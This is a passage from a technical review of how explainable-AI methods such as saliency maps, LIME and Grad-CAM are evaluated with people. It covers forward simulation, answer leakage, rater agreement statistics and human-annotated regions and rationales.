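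Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but in some of these the improvement came mostly from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and when the maps led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

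Only one study in the review tested heatmaps during routine work in an emergency department. It gave 45 doctors an accurate AI system with Grad-CAM maps to help them interpret chest X-rays for COVID-19, and found no effect on their diagnoses. Other studies in the review got better results by showing similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis, which agrees with the success of nearest neighbours on ImageNet. Ud Din and colleagues think such explanations work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted region.

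Few of the 51 studies tested whether explanations make people accept errors. Eleven considered safety, and six tested it directly. In one of these six, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment outside their main sample, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, alone or combined with numerical descriptions, did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't have been the reason.

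## Predicting the model's output from its explanation

Team accuracy can undervalue a map that faithfully explains a classifier's mistake. Forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim described in 2017, avoids this by having a person predict the model's output, right or wrong, from the input and an explanation. For the photograph of the bee eater, the correct response would be "lorikeet", because that is the model's output.

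*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested people on photographs of birds, distinguishes predicting the model's output from finding the true answer. A participant can name the bird correctly but fail to predict that the classifier will get it wrong, or predict the classifier's wrong label without knowing what the bird is.

Forward simulation is therefore a closer test of faithfulness than team accuracy is. Someone who has learned from saliency maps that a network recognises wolves by the snow can predict that it will call a husky on a snowy field a wolf. If the maps are wrong about the snow, that prediction should fail. The link is still indirect, because the person has to read the maps, infer a rule and apply it to a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that a full list of a classifier's parameters would be an entirely faithful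 explanation but far too complex for anyone to use.

People can often predict a model's outputs fairly well after seeing a few examples without any explanation. The usual measure subtracts this:

Gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Accuracy here is the share of inputs for which the person's prediction matches the model's output.

### Leaked answers and true labels

An explanation can raise people's scores by revealing the model's output. LIME's standard display includes the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees the display for the test input can read off the output. Heatmaps can also reveal it. Colin and colleagues imagine an attribution method that encodes only the prediction. People who saw its maps during the test would score perfectly but learn nothing about how the classifier works. The simplest remedy is to explain one set of inputs and test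 people on another.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a statistical remedy for written explanations, with a language model as the predictor. It checks whether the predictor can guess the output from the explanation alone, without the input. It then computes the gain separately for explanations that leak (g₁) and those that don't (g₀), and averages the two:

LAS = ½ (g₀ + g₁)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and bring a gain of 30 points, while the other 20 bring none. The plain average gain is 24 points, but the adjusted gain is 15. Leaking is common even in good explanations. Explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another, according to the method's 2020 estimates.

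A person can also score well by guessing the true label. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, anyone who knows the subject can match 90% of its outputs while ignoring the explanation. Subtracting the score people get without explanations doesn't fully solve this, because a map may help them see what is in the picture. Suppose there are two classes and the map helps people name the true one 10 percentage points more often. Their agreement with the classifier then rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, although they have learned nothing about it. If the researchers choose test images so that the classifier is right on half of them, the same map doesn't raise agreement.

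*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) shows that people's predictions of a network's output lean strongly towards the true label. Its 64 participants predicted whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or horse in 14 new images. For each image, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of the images. This is a form of belief bias, the tendency to judge something by whether it fits what one already believes.

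The maps raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7% in the 2020 experiment, which was only just significant. They had a much larger effect on which features participants mentioned. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they thought the network was sensitive to were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. But a map of one image doesn't show how much the score would fall if the ears were hidden, and it can't highlight a property of the whole picture, such as poor contrast. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may even draw attention away from such properties when they matter.

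### Film reviews and incomes

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their experiment to rule out both leaks and guessing. They trained one neural network to judge whether an excerpt from a film review was positive and another to predict from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 tests in total. Each test used one explanation method and one of the two networks.

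The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the network's outputs.
2. They predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without explanations for those inputs.

The gain is accuracy in the fourth phase minus accuracy in the second. The network's correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, and participants knew this.

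Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual test. Participants saw an input and the network's output, then predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output. Half of the edits changed the output.

LIME was the only standard feature attribution method among the five explanation methods they tested. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of a certain word. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips, and the prototype method shows a similar known case together with importance scores. A composite explanation combined these four methods.

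Across both kinds of test in 2020, LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.25 percentage points from about 71%, with a 95% margin of error of 8.83 points. On film reviews it raised accuracy by 0.99 points. No other method produced a significant gain on either dataset, although the prototype method gained 9.53 points on the counterfactual tests.

The income result is encouraging but not very secure. Hase and Bansal compared ten combinations of method and dataset. If no method helped and the tests were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one result as strong as LIME's (p = 0.014). Colin and colleagues object that every participant did the round without explanations first, so practice could explain some of the gain. But practice can't have helped much, because participants did the rounds in the same order for several other methods and gained almost nothing. The margins of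 error are around 9 points or more for nearly every method, so moderate benefits could have gone unnoticed.

One film review shows how forward prediction can expose a bad attribution. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and a version with three words changed as negative. LIME had given five words of the original, including the three that were changed, weights below 0.04, compared with a constant term of 0.91. A reader could not tell from the explanation that changing those three words could reverse the output, and Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME had failed to find what the prediction depended on. After seeing explanations from the various methods, participants gave the right answer in only 7 of 13 cases.

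Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. In the 2020 counterfactual tests, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on incomes. The composite explanations were among the best rated, at 5.10 on incomes, but improved accuracy there by only 0.33 points.

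Hase and Bansal acknowledge that the ratings may still be related to usefulness, since both ranges allow for a modest positive effect. They also didn't check the ratings against the forward test. Even so, the result weakens the case for visual inspection. If people can't tell which explanations help them predict a model, their approval of a saliency map is poor evidence that the map shows how the model works.

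*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) gave participants more freedom while they were learning, letting them edit the inputs and see how the model's prediction and its explanation changed. They still predicted outputs for new examples only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help. This was true even of a linear model that adds up a weight for each word. Those weights describe the model's whole computation, so an inaccurate attribution method is unlikely to explain the failure.

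### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on images in 2021, with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images, each with the classifier's output and, depending on their group, a heatmap. They then predicted the output for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the first five during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory. One group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps of the most eye-catching parts of the images, made without using the classifier, much like the salient-object maps in the lorikeet study.

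The researchers used three pairs of classes. A deliberately biased network separated huskies from wolves by the background. A second network separated two families of plants by their leaves, which lay people can't do. The third pair was kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which a standard ResNet-50 often confused. For the huskies and wolves and for the foxes, the classifiers were right on half of the images.

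Colin and colleagues divide each group's accuracy by the accuracy without heatmaps. The table instead gives the 2021 accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three sessions, so that readers can subtract to find the gain. Bold marks a significant improvement over no heatmap.

| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Eye-catching regions, no classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
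| Plain gradients | 65.6 | **84.8** | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | **83.4** | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0** | **85.0** | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | **74.9** | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5** | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The task with huskies and wolves gives the best evidence about faithfulness. Grad-CAM produced a gain of 21 points, while heatmaps made without the classifier produced none. In the lorikeet study, by contrast, people judged labels about equally well with Grad-CAM and with salient-object maps. The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, so a heatmap had to highlight the background to be useful, and people's own knowledge of dogs did not help. A large gain under these conditions is hard to explain unless Grad-CAM's maps showed something true about this network.

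*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, concludes from the control group's results that people predict a model's output less well with heatmaps made without the model than with no heatmaps. In the 2021 data, they did worse on the dogs and foxes but not on the leaves, and all the differences were small.

The best method changed with the task, and on foxes no method helped. Plain gradients were among the weakest methods on huskies and wolves but among the strongest on leaves. A coarse heatmap may be enough to show colour or texture spread over a snowy background, whereas leaf veins need fine detail, but the experiment didn't test this.

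In 2021, Colin and colleagues examined whether the methods' scores on a perturbation test of faithfulness could explain how much their heatmaps helped people. The scores were only weakly related to usefulness, and the relation may even have been negative, since some methods with the best scores were among the least useful. The scores did not explain the failure on foxes either.

The weak correlation between perturbation scores and human gains doesn't show that faithful maps are less useful. It comes from only six methods on three datasets, and the methods also differed in how easy their maps are to read. Perturbation tests can also favour methods that remove pixels in the same way as the test. The correlation can't show whether the perturbation score or the human gain is the poorer measure of faithfulness.

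Visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor of failure. A heatmap may show that the classifier used a fox's ears without showing whether it responded to their width, shape or colour. If the two species' ears look much alike, knowing where to look is of little use. Colin and colleagues conclude that heatmaps need supplementing with information about what the classifier detected in a region.

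*VisionLogic* (2025) repeated their experiment with explanations that show visual concepts, which are meant to supply this information. On the foxes, people using the best of three such methods were only 0.98 times as accurate as people with no explanation. Missing information about *what* is in a region may be part of the problem, but showing concepts has not solved it.

### Pictures and planted captions

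Researchers can also skip the prediction and ask people directly what the model used, if the researchers already know the answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In others, the researchers replaced some or all of the captions with random words. A network could learn to classify these pictures by the object, by the caption or by both.

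To find out which, they tested each network on pictures without captions. If it still did well, they concluded that it relied on the image. They call this an approximate ground truth. It is imperfect because a network that can do well without captions might still use them when they are present. However, when all the captions in training were wrong, learning to read them would have done little to improve the network's predictions.

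Fifty online workers then judged two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only wrong ones. Each worker did six tasks for a single network, one for each combination of the three objects and two attribution methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their saliency maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the image and the caption each were, and said how confident they were.

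In this 2017 experiment, workers using the maps answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image, but workers who judged the network trained on correct captions thought the caption mattered more. Those who judged the other network saw no difference between the two.

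People's confidence is sometimes more informative. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, it averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. Participants were choosing between birds, and they could also judge by looking at the birds themselves.

The caption experiment can't show whether a wrong answer came from a bad map or from a worker misreading a good one. Printed letters have sharp edges, and some attribution methods highlight edges whatever the network has learned, as the sanity checks later showed. A worker who trusted such a map would choose the caption. But a worker might also have misread a sound map, because a few bright letters stand out more than faint highlighting spread over a cab. There is some evidence that the maps were at fault, because whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not, even though both described the same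 network and the same people read them.

### Heatmaps with known errors

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a simulated AI and no real attribution method, to separate the effect of the attribution map from that of the reader. They generated random curves of 200 points and added either a peak or a valley 30 points long to each. The AI labelled a curve "Class A" if it had the added peak and "Class B" if it had the valley. The curves also had natural ups and downs of similar size, so people could hardly find the added part without help.

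A heatmap highlighted a stretch of each curve. The researchers positioned the highlight to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region, with a different level for each of four groups of about 50 people. Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 curves with feedback, then for 20 test curves without it. The heatmap also appeared during the test, but its position was unrelated to the class, so participants had to look at the curve underneath.

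| Correctness of the heatmap | Accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted the AI's output significantly less accurately with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with heatmaps that were 85% or 100% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, as the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 15 points. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But people were already close to guessing, at 54.4% accuracy, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

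With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. In this task, a high score was good evidence that the heatmap was fairly accurate, but a low score was only weak evidence that it was inaccurate, because more than half of the participants with fully correct heatmaps scored below 80%. The same caution applies to the null result on foxes.

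Participants who predicted the AI's output well did not always name the rule it used. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heatmaps, 12 named peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned more than they could put into words. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Their sense of understanding fell only from 59% with perfect heatmaps to 37% with the worst ones, and their ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

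Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they can't tell whether the less accurate heatmaps were useless or misleading. The simulated AI was also always right, so any heatmap that showed the true pattern was faithful to the AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a faithful heatmap of a flawed rule.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as the predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had a language model predict other models' answers to follow-up questions. They compared feature attributions put into words with explanations the models had written themselves. The two kinds of explanation improved the predictions by different amounts, and the effects varied with the model and the format.

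Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) that the predictor can predict outputs without using the explanation. They used four language models with up to 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of text classifiers. In the full version of the test, the language model was given 20 texts, each with the classifier's output and an explanation, such as word scores from LIME. It then predicted the outputs for new texts without explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on about half of them.

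When the classifier's right and wrong outputs are balanced, a predictor that always gives the true label scores about 0.5. Yet on several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 given only the task and the class names, without examples or explanations. To reach 0.7, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the same texts were hard for both. Balancing the outputs, as Hase and Bansal did in their tests with people, therefore doesn't stop a predictor from scoring well through its own knowledge of the task.

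On IMDB film reviews, the language models almost always gave the true label, whatever explanations they had seen, and agreed with the classifier only about half the time. They were labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Explicit instructions to reproduce that output, even when their own label would differ, generally lowered their scores.

LIME's word scores brought a small but significant gain with one of the four language models, a significant loss with another and no significant change with the other two. When Poché and colleagues compared ten attribution methods, LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was only 0.001 to 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the differences between methods was significant, so a researcher couldn't use these results to choose one.

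Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" stops a language model from solving the task directly, but explanations can again help by leaking the class name. Poché and colleagues added an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It reveals what the hidden label stands for but not how the classifier decides. In tests of concept-based explanations, it beat every real method.

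These results don't prove that the language models ignored the explanations. The clearest gains came on an emotion dataset with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helped less. Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might behave differently. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors and choosing new or difficult tasks that a language model can't solve from what it already knows. A task using random curves like those of Baer and colleagues would be one example.

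## How results change with the people asked

A rating study or a human-AI task may give different results with new participants, and Wang and colleagues count this poor reproducibility among the main drawbacks of human evaluation. Critics often call such evaluations subjective, by which they may mean any of three things.

Results can depend on people's opinions, their choice of the region that counts as right, or their performance on a task. A rater who gives a heatmap of a windmill 4 out of 5 is reporting how good it looks to them, and nobody can mark that score as wrong. When annotators choose the correct region, one may draw a box around the whole windmill and another only around its sails, and both have done what the researcher asked. Researchers measure performance, such as the share of labels a participant judges correctly, by checking every answer against the true label or the model's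 output. Performance still depends on what the participant knows, so the same map can help one group and not another.

The pointing game always gives the same hit or miss for a given map and marked region, so its subjectivity lies entirely in the annotator's choice of region. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, noticed that Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of windmills and lighthouses, whereas people mostly drew around the upper part. The same map, peaking near the foot of a windmill, is a hit if the annotator boxed the whole building and a miss if the annotator boxed only the sails.

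### Measuring agreement

An average can hide how much raters disagree. Suppose three people rank three attribution methods, giving 1 to the best:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of ranks | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Average rank | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

Method A has the best average, and a paper could present it as the method people prefer, although one of the three raters put it last. Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agree, on a scale from 0 to 1:

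W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of raters, n is the number of methods, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each method's rank sum and the average rank sum. The average rank sum in the table is 6, so S = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and W = 24/216 = 0.11. If a fourth rater ranked the methods as Rater 3 did, every rank sum would be 8, W would be 0 and no method would win.

The meaning of W also depends on the number of raters. If m raters rank at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.33 for three raters and 0.03 for 33. A W of 0.11 is therefore below the random average for three raters, but from 33 raters it would suggest a weak shared preference.

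Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for scores and categories, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) treats values above 0.8 as highly reliable, values from 0.67 to 0.79 as moderate and positive values below that as low. In its study of explanations for bird classifications, raters agreed moderately about sparrows but considerably less about blackbirds. The overall alpha for all the birds fell between the two and described neither group well.

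These statistics don't measure how carefully people worked. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026) gives unusual detail about its five raters, who assigned explanations to the errors of a network that estimates distances from a single photograph. One rated quickly and reported medium confidence in every answer. Two others were authors of the paper, and on 20 practice items their answers matched the reference only 50% and 55% of the time. The paper kept all five raters in its main analysis. This is sound practice because researchers who drop raters after seeing their answers can influence the result, but the consensus of such a group is an unreliable standard for judging an explanation method.

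### Snakes, sphinxes and the word "lustful"

Agreement can also change with the question, even when the people and the picture stay the same. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. In a 2025 online survey, 33 people with at least basic knowledge of art history looked at seven artworks, each with two target words or phrases, such as "snake" and "arm outstretched" for a painting of Adam and Eve. Participants marked the relevant parts of the picture, then ranked the maps from seven attribution methods by how well they reflected what they had marked.

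Agreement between people, measured by W, was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, 0.71 for the snake and 0.62 for "left foot" in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*. It was low for "Sphinx" in the same painting and for "lustful" in a picture of a musician, and no method stood out for either word. People have to interpret a picture to decide which part of it is lustful, so they agree less about that than about where a snake is.

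The participants who agreed weren't necessarily right about the painting. Ingres painted three left feet: Oedipus's, the Sphinx's (hard to see in the shadow) and a severed one at the lower edge. Schneider thinks participants probably noticed only the most prominent foot, yet their rankings of the maps still converged. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked Mary Magdalene and another woman, probably Mary of Clopas, as the Virgin Mary. They would presumably prefer a map that highlights all three women to one that highlights only the Virgin. If CLIP confuses the women too, the preferred map is also the faithful one, but only because the people and the model happened to make the same mistake.

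Across all the pictures, participants ranked CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM highest and put Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM near the bottom. The bottom three also came last when Schneider compared maps with bounding boxes on nearly 2,000 artworks. A small group of people can therefore reproduce much of the ranking from a large benchmark. This is useful when no benchmark exists, but the agreement adds little evidence about CLIP, because maps score well on both tests by matching regions that people chose.

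### How researchers collect human regions

Drawing boxes is one of several ways to find out which parts of an image matter to people. Müller and colleagues list studies that tracked people's eyes, had them outline regions, let them clear a blurred picture by rubbing it with the mouse, or asked them to rank ready-made pieces of the image by relevance. Some of these procedures determine in advance whether the background can count. For example, people who may select only parts inside an object's outline can't mark the snow behind a husky, even if they used it themselves.

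In their own 2023 experiment, Müller and colleagues collected image regions from the same 25 people in three ways. Participants first sorted 60 photographs into six categories, such as "office" and "desert", while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They then sorted the photographs again and deliberately looked at the parts that mattered most. In the last round, they also outlined the most relevant area. For each procedure, the researchers combined all participants' data and kept the 5% of each photograph with the most weight. They applied the same 5% cutoff to Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet-152, a classifier trained on photographs of places.

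The table gives the overlap between these regions in 2023, measured as the share of one region that the other covers. Two regions of this size placed at random would overlap by about 0.05 on average.

| Regions compared | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous and deliberate gaze | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
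| Grad-CAM and spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM and deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM and drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The regions people drew for deserts and wheat fields had little in common with the regions they had looked at. Grad-CAM matched people's drawings fairly well for lighthouses and windmills but no better than chance for landscapes. It matched their eye movements less closely than their drawings for the buildings and, if anything, slightly more closely for the landscapes.

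Each procedure has its own distortions. People looked at boats near a lighthouse and at anyone sitting in an office, and they favoured the centre of the picture even when nothing informative was there. When drawing, people left out the boats but disagreed about what to include. In a desert scene, some outlined nearly all the sand and others a small patch of it. On average, the areas at least one person drew covered 73.7% of an indoor scene, compared with 18.5% for the areas at least one person looked at spontaneously.

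The results also depend on the measure. When Müller and colleagues correlated the full maps instead of comparing the top 5%, Grad-CAM's correlation with the drawings in 2023 was 0.55 for lighthouses and windmills, 0.52 for indoor scenes and 0.55 for landscapes, so landscapes no longer matched poorly. The order of the tasks may also explain part of the difference between gaze and drawing, because everyone drew last, when they were seeing each photograph for the third time. These regions combine data from 25 people, so a benchmark with one annotator per image would probably vary more.

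In a follow-up reported in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested whether differences between the regions obtained from humans affect how well people and a network can use them. They blacked out everything except the selected 5% of each photograph and asked 24 new participants whether what remained fitted a label. The wrong labels came from the most similar category, such as "wheat field" for a desert. People made errors on 7.7% of the regions from deliberate gaze and 7.8% of the drawn ones. For lighthouses and windmills, however, ResNet-152 had the right category among its five best guesses for 80% of the drawn regions but only 35% of the gaze regions.

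The network even did better with the drawn regions than with Grad-CAM's, for which its top five categories included the right one only 30% of the time. A photograph that is 95% black is unlike anything in the network's training data, so this result doesn't show that people's drawings explain ResNet-152 better than Grad-CAM does. Müller and colleagues also suspect that the scattered blobs of the gaze regions caused the network trouble that people didn't notice. The result does show that people can regard two regions as equivalent when the network performs differently on them, so people's judgement is a poor guide to what the network can use.

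Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Eye into AI*, collected human choices through an online game. For each of three explanation methods, a player saw ten explanations of GoogLeNet's classification of an image and picked four as hints to help another player guess what the image showed. The method had ranked five of the ten highest and the other five lowest, so picking at random would give 50% from the top half. The 50 players took 86% of their hints from the top half with Grad-CAM, 68.5% with LIME and 59% with feature visualisation, which generates abstract pictures of what activates parts of the network.

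The game's purpose shaped these choices. Players looked for hints that another person would recognise, and a parrot's head is a good hint whether or not GoogLeNet used it. Morrison and colleagues also chose single-object photographs that the network had classified correctly. In such photographs, the most recognisable part is especially likely to be the part the network used, so the high figure for Grad-CAM may not hold for cluttered scenes or misclassified images.

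### Highlighted words

A rationale is the set of words an annotator marks in a text to justify its label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) examined six collections of rationales in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They found large differences between collections and between the classes within a collection, but didn't compare annotators with one another. Rationales covered 11.3% of the words in long film reviews, where annotators weren't told to find all the evidence, and 25.2% in a collection of sentence pairs, where they were told to mark every relevant word. In Wikipedia comments, annotators marked personal attacks but marked almost nothing in harmless comments, because no particular word makes a comment harmless.

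Carton and colleagues then applied a kind of perturbation test to the human rationales. If p is the probability that a model gives its predicted class for the full text, p₁ the probability when it sees only the rationale, and p₂ the probability when it sees everything else, the two scores are

Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p − p₁)

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p − p₂)

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being positive. The probability is 60% when the model is given only the words marked as the rationale, and 50% when those words are removed. Sufficiency is then 1 − (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.7, and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A rationale that contains what the model relied on should score high on both.

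Human rationales often scored low on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. In one 2020 example, a model had to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator didn't mark the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, an annotator marked only one of two insults in a comment. The model could still recognise the attack from the other insult, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. Both annotators had marked something reasonable, and a person could probably have inferred what they left out.

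The scores also depended on the model. In five of the six collections in 2020, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler. The marked words were the same for each model, so they could serve as a standard for faithfulness only if they were right for all of these models at once.

Carton and colleagues caution that the scores can mislead. Their model for Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment seemed almost perfectly sufficient. After they adjusted for the model's prediction on empty text, these rationales were barely more informative than no text.

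People also vary in how they read a program's highlighting. Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked online workers how important highlighted words had been to a model. The colour showed each word's importance directly, but irrelevant features such as word length still influenced the answers. Two words with the same score can therefore seem unequally important, and a person's rating of a saliency map partly depends on the words in the text.

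### What people know

Wang and colleagues use the bullmastiff, a breed of guard dog, to illustrate how raters' knowledge affects their scores. A rater who doesn't know the breed may score a map that highlights the features of dogs in general above one that highlights what distinguishes a bullmastiff. A dog breeder wouldn't make this mistake, but if the network told bullmastiffs from other classes by general features, the breeder would mark down a faithful map for missing the features that matter to breeders.

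Subject experts also disagree about regions. In the 2021 benchmark, radiologists' outlines of the same finding on a chest X-ray matched imperfectly. There is little evidence on whether expertise changes people's opinions of maps. In Schneider's survey, people with basic knowledge of art history liked CLIP Surgery best and those with more knowledge slightly preferred LeGrad, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Only about a dozen participants had more than basic knowledge, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

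Knowing how AI works is a separate kind of expertise, and it gave no clear advantage to the few machine learning experts who used Grad-CAM in the lorikeet study. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI, using explanations in words or numbers instead of heatmaps. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, though for different reasons. Specialists may therefore be no more reliable than lay people at judging an explanation, and two groups can give an explanation the same rating even if they understand it differently.

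In a small sample, one person can change which differences are significant. Before the experiment with similar wrong labels, Müller and colleagues had run an easier version with 24 other people. One man made errors on 40% to 45% of the indoor scenes with three of the four kinds of region, while the others averaged under 4%. With him included, Grad-CAM's regions were neither significantly harder to classify than the drawn ones nor significantly easier than those from XRAI, another attribution method. Both differences would have been significant without him. The researchers saw no principled reason to exclude him and waited for the second experiment. In that experiment, Grad-CAM's regions did cause significantly more errors than the drawn ones, but the overall difference between Grad-CAM and XRAI was again not significant.

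### When raters agree

Human ratings are sometimes more stable than this. After the classification tasks, Müller and colleagues had 32 people rate from 1 to 10 how well each region showed its category. The ratings generally followed the same pattern as the errors and response times, but more consistently. In *OpenVAM*, Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts where people will look in an image and explains the prediction in words, for instance that a rider's bright shirt stands out against a dark horse. They graded these explanations with a language model, whose scores correlated well with human ratings. This would hardly be possible if the ratings had varied at random, so people seem able to apply a shared standard to such texts.

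The task partly explains this. The texts are about human attention, so human judgement is a reasonable standard for them. Raters can see whether the shirt is bright, and they know from experience what catches the eye. Someone rating a classifier's saliency map can see whether it covers the bird, but has no comparable way to check whether the network used the bird.

For that reason, agreement about a map isn't evidence that the map is faithful. Suppose rater i gives a map the score

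sᵢ = p + eᵢ

where p is how plausible the map looks to people in general and eᵢ is that rater's personal deviation. If the deviations are small, agreement is high. If researchers add raters, the deviations tend to cancel out and the average score approaches p. It gives a more and more precise measurement of plausibility, but faithfulness doesn't appear in the formula. In 2018, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. A thousand careful raters would presumably give the two maps nearly the same score, and they might agree with one another almost perfectly.

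## How results change with the task and its presentation

The top-ranked attribution method can change with the task, even if the methods compared and the kind of participant stay the same. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed this in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* by comparing plain gradients with integrated gradients on neural networks that answer questions about a passage of text.

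The three networks differed in quality. The good one was a version of BERT, a widely used language network, trained on questions about Wikipedia passages. A smaller, medium-quality network scored about 20 points lower on F1, a measure of how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. The researchers trained the third network to answer every question with the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. If a question about the word "Norman" ends in "first recorded?", this network answers "recorded", although the correct answer is "9th century".

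### Predicting a good network and an odd one

In the forward simulation test, 123 online workers each saw 35 questions and marked the words they expected the network to choose. They then saw its choice, so they could learn as they went. Some workers saw only the question and the passage, while others also saw the ten words with the highest attribution scores highlighted. Some passages contained an extra sentence that tends to mislead networks but not people. González and colleagues used the good network and the odd one, and left out each worker's first 15 answers as practice.

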